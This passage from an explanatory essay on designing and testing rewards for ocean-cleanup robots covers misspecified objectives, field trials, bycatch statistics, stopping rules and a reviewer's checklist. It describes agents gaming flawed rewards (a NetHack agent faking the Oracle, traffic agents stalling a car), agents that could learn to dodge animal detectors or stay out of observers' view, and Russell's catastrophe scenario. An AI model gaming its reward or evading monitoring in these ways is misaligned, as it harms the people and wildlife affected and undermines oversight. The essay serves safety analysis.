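The comparison between washed and unwashed shores isn't a controlled experiment, because crews were more likely to wash the worst-oiled ones. The washing was also meant to remove loose oil that could float off and coat otters and seabirds. But a reward for oil-free rock would have given the hot-water jets a nearly perfect score, while a count of living rockweed before and after the first day's washing would have shown the damage immediately.

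Mechanical beach grooming is a milder case that happens every week. Tractors drag rakes or sieves through the sand and remove litter together with wrack, the stranded seaweed that feeds sandhoppers, beetles and, through them, shorebirds. In a survey of 15 southern California beaches, published in 2003, Jenifer Dugan and colleagues found that animals associated with wrack made up, on average, more than 37% of the species on ungroomed beaches. Groomed beaches had fewer species, fewer animals and less living matter in total.

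A robot rewarded for leaving no objects on the sand would remove kelp as well as litter. Operators would notice the problem on the first day from the weight of seaweed in its hopper. Closing part of the beach to the robot could be enough to fix it. Beach managers in California already keep rakes above the highest tide line while the grunion, a small fish, has eggs in the sand.

### Habitats unlike the training setting

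A reward that is adequate in the environment it was designed for can be wrong in another. Suppose engineers train a litter-collecting vessel in a port that is at least four metres deep. The propeller never touches the bottom, so nobody includes a penalty for cutting plants. The harbour authority then sends the vessel to a lagoon 0.6 metres deep, where the propeller cuts the seagrass. The vessel's score doesn't change because it still collects litter just as well. Inverse reward design would treat the penalty for cutting plants as unknown instead of zero, but only if the vessel can sense plants.

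The policy can fail as well as the reward. Bora trained one version of the humanoid with its arms fixed. When he later held one of its arms out sideways, the robot tipped further and further and fell within about two seconds. A vessel trained with an empty net might handle just as badly with a full one, and could damage a nearby reef.

Training on real hardware doesn't remove the problem, because a learning system can come to rely on accidental features of its surroundings. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which researchers had a program evolve an electronic circuit to produce a steady signal. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that picked up waves from nearby computers. It scored almost perfectly but would presumably have been useless away from them. A vessel trained on one pond might likewise depend on a pump that happens to push the litter into one corner.

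The vessel's logs can give some warning. If the depth, current or plant cover falls outside the range in its training, the vessel should stop or call someone. This works only for conditions the vessel measures, and one trained in a deep port might have no depth sounder.

### Harm outside the measured area or period

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a city that measures traffic speed only on highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The paper calls this an error of scope. Similarly, a cleanup vessel scored on the litter left inside a mapped area could push some of it over the boundary with its wash, or under a pier, out of camera view. If the count inside falls by 100 pieces and the net holds 60, the other 40 have sunk, drifted away or moved just outside the boundary. A survey of the water there would help to tell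 which.

Averages can hide damage even inside the area. Bora let a robot move on to harder exercises whenever its average error was small. In one exercise, the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average error across all joints and moments was about 4 degrees, so the program kept advancing. Similarly, if a vessel destroys the habitat in one of a harbour's 50 zones, the average loss is 2%, but a reviewer who asks for the worst zone will see a loss of 100%.

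Reward functions also have boundaries in time. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* that an agent will push harm beyond whatever time horizon its designer chooses. They offer no measured case, but the mechanism follows from the formula for total reward, which counts nothing after the last step. If an episode ends on 31 August, a vessel earns no reward for protecting seeds that sprout in October. To detect such harm, somebody has to survey the site after the vessels have left.

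### Damage that appears only at fleet scale

Some harm cannot be detected from any single vessel's log. Suppose wading birds can feed on a mudflat for four hours at low tide, and each passing vessel scares them off for ten minutes. If one vessel passes every hour, the birds lose 40 minutes of feeding, which they can probably make up elsewhere. If six vessels each pass every hour, ten minutes apart, the birds lose all four hours. Each vessel's log still shows only four short disturbances, as it would if that vessel worked alone.

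Beach grooming is a likely cause of the decline of two species of isopod, small relatives of woodlice, along the coast of southern California. They live on the upper beach and have no drifting larvae, so they can't easily return to a beach once they are gone. Grooming one beach among many wild ones would matter little, but in 2014 David Hubbard and colleagues reported that both species had disappeared from many beaches where earlier surveys had found them. Erosion and sea walls are other likely causes.

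Fleets can also change how people behave. Lambert and colleagues note that a news recommender rewarded for clicks may lead editors to write different headlines, an effect that the reward doesn't include. If people drop more litter in a harbour because they see robots collecting it, every vessel's score goes up. Expanding gradually would let the harbour group check whether harm per vessel stays the same as the fleet grows. In the mudflat example, the birds lose the same 40 minutes for each vessel added, up to the sixth, but the harm to them probably isn't proportional to the minutes lost, so the group would need to count birds as well.

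### Whether better agents behave worse

Making agents smarter can make these mistakes worse. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses and a video game) and trained networks of different sizes on each. For five of the nine, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

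The traffic simulation shows such a change. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed, while one controlled car waits to join a highway. Small neural networks let the car merge, which slows the others slightly, while large ones stop it on the ramp. With invented numbers, 20 cars at 22 metres per second average 22, while 19 cars at 25 and one standing still average 23.75. The reward rises even though one driver never completes the journey. Similarly, a cleanup fleet scored on the average time between spotting litter and collecting it might never approach a net that is hard to free.

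The other four rewards caused no such drop as networks grew, so greater ability doesn't always make things worse. In the video game, however, the true reward under one of those four rose at first, then fell with longer training. Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a good correlation in early tests is weak reassurance. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar, later example from the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep underground. It stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until another creature looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents, which were worse at exploring, had never found this trick.

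Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this reasoning to its limit. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They prove that keeping such an agent above a chosen safety threshold V† requires a minimum amount of information about what people want:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, v)

I is the number of bits of information that the written reward contains about the true reward. p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far V† lies above v, where v is roughly the value to expect from maximising an arbitrary reward.

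If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as a small photograph, if p is one in a million, and at least 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes for a software agent that runs a company's code. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on quantities that are very hard to measure.

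The proof also makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that killing one turtle is bad would reveal nothing about killing two. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could stay just as large. The proof also assumes that nobody revises the reward after the agent starts learning about its environment, and they suggest continual revision as a possible solution.

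Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and disaster comes from competent behaviour. They also show that a sufficiently restrained agent can do some good even if its reward contains very little information. The first claim is only partly true for a boat. Random thrust won't empty a bay of fish, but over a shallow seagrass bed it cuts the seagrass.

### Russell's ocean and today's robots

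In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a thought experiment in which governments ask a very capable AI system to reverse ocean acidification. Because they know that goals can be badly specified, they insist that the by-products must not be toxic and that no fish may be harmed. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that does the job quickly, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates.

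One objection is that no cleanup robot could do anything like this. Batista's catamaran controls only two thrusters. A quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen weighs about 300 trillion tonnes, nearly a trillion times the weight of all the waste that The Ocean Cleanup's ships collected in the 18 campaigns described earlier. A badly chosen reward can't give a boat control over chemistry. Marklund and colleagues' theorem supports the objection, since it predicts catastrophe only from extraordinarily capable agents.

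The objection answers Russell's scenario, at least for the vessels now at work, but it is much weaker as a reason to stop worrying about the reward. The crews in Alaska had only hoses and warm water, yet they killed a great deal of shore life in one summer while doing what their measure of success required. A small vessel with an ordinary propeller could destroy the last bed of a rare clam, and that loss would also be permanent.

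The objection also depends on what the agent controls, which can change while the reward stays the same. In trials, companies already add alkaline minerals to seawater to help it absorb carbon dioxide. Suppose an agent chooses how much to add and where, and is rewarded for lowering the acidity at one sensor. It could earn the most reward by adding the minerals right next to the sensor, which would leave the rest of the bay unchanged and might kill whatever lives around the outlet.

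## Testing the objective before and during deployment

A second sensor on the far side of the bay would reveal that an agent had treated only the water around the first sensor, but by then the minerals would already be in the sea. Designers can find many faults earlier and more cheaply. A sensible order is to compare the reward with expert judgement before training, test the trained agent in simulation, try it at a few sites, and only then deploy it fully, with rules for stopping it.

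### Checking the reward against a ranking

Ecologists who can't say how many points a dead crab is worth can often rank a handful of outcomes from best to worst. The designer then checks whether the reward puts them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

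P is the number of pairs of outcomes that have the same order in the expert's ranking as under the reward, and Q is the number that have the opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The score runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for a reversed order.

Suppose the first reward function for a harbour cleanup agent gives 1 point per kilogram of litter collected and subtracts 5 per animal killed. The revised function subtracts 20 per animal killed and 1 per square metre of seagrass cut.

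| One day's outcome | Litter | Animals killed | Seagrass cut | Ecologists' rank | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful cleaning | 80 kg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Careful cleaning, half a day | 40 kg | 0 | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Staying in port | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast cleaning | 100 kg | 6 | 0 | 4 | 70 | −20 |
| Cleaning over the seagrass | 120 kg | 0 | 200 m² | 5 | 120 | −80 |

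The first reward matches the ecologists' ranking on four of the ten pairs, so it scores −0.2. The revised reward scores 1, but so would a reward with any penalty per animal between about 17 and 30. The ranking rules out bad weights but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use. Asking the ecologists whether a day with 100 kilograms and four deaths is better than staying in port would narrow that range to one side of 25.

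A high score can also hide a serious error. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A plan that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather park. The reward gets only this one pair out of six wrong, so it still scores 0.67. A reviewer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score, and the sample outcomes should include gambles like this one. Ties under the reward are also worth checking, because two outcomes that differ only in seagrass will tie if the reward has no term for it.

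In a test on a small grid world, scores from 12 outcomes closely tracked scores from 1,200. More can go wrong in a harbour, so the variety of outcomes matters more than the exact number. Muslimani and colleagues got variety by partially training agents on different rewards and using the behaviour those agents produced.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for the grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. However, the ranking came from the task's true measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert would make. The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgements and a harder task, setting eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of tests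 when six practitioners set the weights with the score, and in 20% when five others set them without it. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

### Measures to keep out of the reward

Once training starts, the designer should track ecological quantities that the reward doesn't contain. If the reward penalises each second a propeller runs over seagrass, the simulator can also record shoots lost, larvae caught and the time birds spend off their feeding grounds. These measures stop being independent if the designer uses them to pick the best of 50 training runs, so the designer should leave at least one unused until the final test.

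The designer also has to vary whatever ecologists are unsure about. In the neuston model, removing half of the plastic leaves 68% of a large species when all three uncertain quantities are at their midpoints. Spencer and colleagues varied these quantities one at a time. Over the ranges they considered, each is enough to change the answer completely:

| Quantity varied alone | Large neuston left after removing half of the plastic |
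|---|---|
| Growth rate of the neuston | none to 96% |
| Rate at which plastic breaks down | none to 95% |
| Catch of neuston relative to plastic | none to 97% |

Varying one quantity at a time still misses bad combinations. With all three quantities at their worst, removing just 1% of the plastic would eliminate the species. That combination may be very unlikely, but a designer who has never run it can't tell the group how the policy would behave under it. Spencer and colleagues think field trials could measure the relative catch. Designers may also be able to improve it, so it seems the obvious quantity to measure first.

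### What changed between simulation and water

The best evidence on how cleanup agents transfer to real water comes from the catamaran described at the start. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025), Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues hung a 4-kilogram weight on one side of the boat and towed a net of part-filled bottles behind it. The learned controller took 14% longer per metre and used 27% more energy than without the load. A conventional controller, which plans ahead with a model of the boat, slowed down by about as much but used only 9% more energy.

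The learned controller also had much more trouble turning on the spot than in simulation. The researchers noticed from the sound of the propellers that commands seemed to arrive late. With an oscilloscope, they found that a microcontroller limited how fast the thrust could change, which their simulator had not included. Going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds.

For the 2026 trials, Batista and colleagues added the limit to the simulator and trained one policy without it to see how much it mattered. After training, they tested the policy in a second simulator with independently written physics, then on the real boat with programmed targets in place of camera detections, and finally on the real boat with its camera. The first two of these tests used the same 15 targets under 14 conditions, for a total of 210 simulated runs and 210 matching runs on water.

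| Policy and condition | Targets reached, simulation | Targets reached, water | Excess turning, simulation | Excess turning, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the thruster limit | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.21 rad | 0.18 rad |
| Trained without it | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 2.22 rad | 2.15 rad |
| Trained without it, position data 0.1 s late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 2.31 rad | 2.06 rad |

The difference between 14 and 11 targets is too small to conclude much about how the policies perform on water. The amount of turning is more informative, because in the second simulator the faulty policy missed only one target but swerved ten times as much as the good one. A designer who checked only the success rate would probably have deployed it. On water it also used about twice as much energy, and over a seagrass bed the extra thrust could do damage that none of the six performance measures would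 record.

Matched runs would also work for ecological measures, provided that the comparison is made route by route. A designer could predict the bycatch on each route and then count it. The gaps that Batista and colleagues publish equal the differences between each condition's averages, which lets opposite errors cancel. If a simulator predicts five animals on each of two routes, and the boat catches none on one and ten on the other, both averages are five even though each prediction is off by five.

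### Cleaned and uncleaned coves

A good match between simulation and water still doesn't show whether a cove is better off. Ecologists test this with a before-after-control-impact design. They survey some sites that the vessel will clean and some that it won't, both before and after the cleaning starts, and calculate

effect = (after − before at cleaned sites) − (after − before at uncleaned sites)

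Suppose seabed animals fall from 200 to 175 per square metre in the cleaned coves and rise from 190 to 195 in the others. Comparing the cleaned coves before and after gives a loss of 25, and comparing the two groups afterwards gives a loss of 20. The full design gives a loss of 30 because it accounts for the cleaned coves' higher starting count and the rise in the other coves.

The calculation assumes that all the coves would have changed by the same amount without the vessel. Nobody can check this with only one cleaned cove and one uncleaned cove. In the early 1990s, the Australian ecologist A. J. Underwood argued for using several control sites. Suppose there are four coves of each kind, with changes of −30, −10, −45 and −15 in the cleaned coves and +5, −20, +25 and +10 in the uncleaned ones. The estimate is still a loss of 30, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 60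 to roughly no loss. More coves would narrow the interval, and repeated surveys before the cleaning would show how much the differences between coves normally change.

The harbour authority should choose which coves to clean by drawing lots, since crews left to choose will tend to start with the dirtiest, as they did in Alaska. The uncleaned coves have to be far enough away that mud and noise don't reach them. Having volunteers clean a third group by hand would also be useful, because otherwise the benefit of removing litter could hide the damage from the propellers.

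The Ocean Cleanup used only part of this design when it took ten pairs of neuston samples in front of and behind its barrier. Towing the same two nets with no barrier between them would show how much the paired samples differ even without one.

### No turtles in 300 tows

A well-designed trial can still be too short to detect rare deaths. Suppose a vessel makes 300 tows and catches no turtles. If the chance of catching one is p per tow, the chance of no catches in 300 tows is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 tows would catch about 100 turtles.

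Roughly, n clean tows rule out rates above 3/n. If the harbour group will accept at most five turtles in 10,000 tows, it needs about 6,000 clean tows as evidence, which no short trial can provide. This limit is higher if observers miss some of the turtles caught. If they would notice only half, 300 clean tows rule out only rates above 2%.

The formula holds only if the tows are independent. If the vessel made them in 30 groups of ten, each within one small patch on one day, the evidence could be closer to that from 30 independent tows than from 300, and the limit could be closer to 10%. Winter tows are also weak evidence about summer, when turtles may arrive. Retraining the agent weakens the evidence too, because the agent made the clean tows under its old policy.

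### A hundred false alarms

Since a trial can't rule out rare deaths, the vessel needs to detect animals while it works. Suppose 10,000 objects pass its camera and 10 of them are animals. A detector that recognises 95% of animals raises 9.5 true alarms on average. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 pieces of litter, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is for an animal.

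Suppose the agent earns 1 point per piece of litter, and each alarm stops it for as long as it takes to collect five pieces. Heeding all 109 alarms loses about 547 points and saves at most 9.5 animals, so the agent earns more by ignoring them unless the penalty for each animal exceeds about 58 points. With no false alarms, a penalty just above 5 points would be enough to make heeding them worthwhile. If the agent can't ignore an alarm, it may learn to approach objects from angles where the detector rarely responds. A contractor paid by the tonne has a similar incentive to switch the detector off.

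A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 100 to about one, while the true alarms would fall only from 9.5 to 9. Another frame from the same camera wouldn't be independent, because the same glare could cause a false alarm in both. The designer can also make the stop automatic and pause the reward clock until the stop ends. The harbour then loses about 5% of its litter collection, but the agent has no reason to avoid alarms.

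### Observers, cameras and a hatch in the Pacific

System 03 leaves such decisions to its crew. According to The Ocean Cleanup's *How We Ensure An Environmentally Sound Cleanup*, observers watch the collecting bag around the clock, cameras film inside it, and the ships avoid water at temperatures loggerhead turtles favour. The bag has openings where animals can breathe. When somebody spots an animal at risk, the safety hatch blocks the way to the back of the bag and opens an exit underneath. Egger and colleagues report a successful test of the hatch with underwater cameras, and suggest that artificial intelligence could help identify species. Even if the hatch works properly, how well it protects turtles also depends on how often the cameras miss them.

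The last resort is an emergency release that flushes out the whole bag. The crew normally empties the bag about every four days, so using the release could lose nearly four days' catch. An agent rewarded for each kilogram it collects would almost never do that to save one turtle. This seems a good reason to keep the release under human control, however capable the steering program becomes.

Biologists on board record every animal caught. In the 18 campaigns from July 2021 to November 2023, more than 99% of the fish belonged to species listed as Least Concern, and about 98% of the interactions with sharks and rays involved small pygmy and cookiecutter sharks. The turtles included loggerheads, green turtles and olive ridleys, all threatened species. A single bycatch total would mostly count fish, so a reviewer should ask for separate counts for each group of animals.

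Even these records contain only eleven turtle deaths, which is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 5.5 to 20 per 18 campaigns. If the true average was 11 and an improved hatch halved it, another 18 campaigns would have only about an even chance of producing a count low enough to be convincing (five or fewer). Releasing turtle-shaped dummies into the bag and counting how many the cameras find would be a much faster test than waiting for deaths.

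### Rules for stopping and revising

The harbour group should choose its stopping rules before launch, when no one stands to lose a week's catch from a halt. For a vessel that normally kills two animals per trip, it might order a halt after any trip with six or more deaths. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, a vessel behaving normally would trigger this rule on 1.7% of trips, or about three times in a 200-trip season. If the vessel switches to the fast policy that kills ten per trip, there is a 93% chance that the rule stops it after the first trip. If the average doubles to four, the rule takes about five trips on average to stop it. A limit on the season's total would catch slower changes, and for turtles a single death could be enough for a halt and review.

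Somebody also needs to be able to stop the vessel at any moment, and a stop should not reduce the agent's reward. Otherwise, training reinforces whatever makes people less likely to intervene, such as staying out of the observer's view. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that agents trained with Q-learning, a common method, can learn without a bias towards avoiding interruptions, while some other methods need changes. If the radio link fails, the vessel should return to its mooring.

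The weights need revision dates set in advance, for example after each of the divers' two yearly surveys. This makes it harder to postpone a review after a bad season or to loosen a penalty as soon as it becomes inconvenient. After any change, the designer should repeat the ranking and the simulations, and restart the count of clean tows from zero.

### What the law requires

Some of this testing is now legally required on the high seas. The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life beyond national jurisdiction, entered into force on 17 January 2026. It had 86 parties by 24 March, according to National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026), while the United States had signed but not ratified it. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty* explains that companies planning activities that could harm marine life must carry out impact assessments that meet the treaty's standards.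 Screening starts when an activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or when its effects are poorly understood. A cleanup that catches neuston would probably meet the second condition.

The state responsible for the activity decides whether it can go ahead, so much depends on how strict that state is. Important details are also unsettled. The treaty took effect before its scientific body existed, and High Seas Alliance's *CBD COP-17 Briefings* (2026) dates the first conference of the parties to January 2027.

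Before the treaty, states already had a general duty under the law of the sea to assess activities that might cause significant harm and to keep monitoring the risk. The Netherlands had this duty for The Ocean Cleanup's work, and passed parts of it to the organisation in a June 2018 agreement. Spencer and colleagues found that the agreement requires precautions and a monitoring plan, but limits the plan to the first year at sea. It sets no concrete environmental standards, does not distinguish between one system and a fleet, and does not mention an impact assessment.

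The Ocean Cleanup says instead that the 2018 agreement formalised its voluntary assessments. Spencer and colleagues are more specific about what the agreement contains, so their account seems the safer guide to what the organisation had to do. The organisation did commission assessments. The first, in 2018, left out neuston, which the second, in 2021, identified as possibly the group most affected. Even when an organisation commissions an assessment, much can depend on what it covers.

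An assessment describes a learning agent's activity at one point in time. If the operator retrains the policy or adds ten vessels, the assessment no longer describes the current activity. A permit could specify the policy version and fleet size it covers, and require a new screening when either changes. In harbours and rivers, national law determines whether any such permit is needed.

### A reviewer's checklist

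| Stage | Question | Send it back if |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Who chose the ends, and what did they leave out? | the only stated end is kilograms or items |
| Baseline | What does the designer compare harm with? | natural recovery hides damage |
| Reward | Does it order sample outcomes as ecologists do? | there is a score but no list of disagreements |
| Weights | How much litter offsets one death of each kind? | nobody has shown these trades to the group |
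| Simulation | Which ecological measures are outside the reward? | there are none, or the designer used them all to pick the policy |
| Uncertainty | Which parameters did the designer vary, and did they vary together? | the results use midpoints only |
| Transfer | Do matched runs agree one by one? | only averages or success rates appear |
| Field trial | Are there several cleaned and uncleaned sites, surveyed before and after? | the crew chose which sites to clean |
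| Rare deaths | What is the highest rate the trial can't rule out, times the planned tows? | "none observed" stands in for a limit |
| Detector | How many false alarms come with each true one? | stopping costs the agent or contractor money |
| Counting | Who counts the bycatch, by species? | the steering program controls the count |
| Stopping | What halts the vessel, and who can override it? | the operator will decide after an incident |
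| Revision | When do the weights come up for review? | there is no date, or no retesting after a change |
| Law | Which state is responsible, and what did it assess? | the assessment covers a smaller fleet or an older policy |
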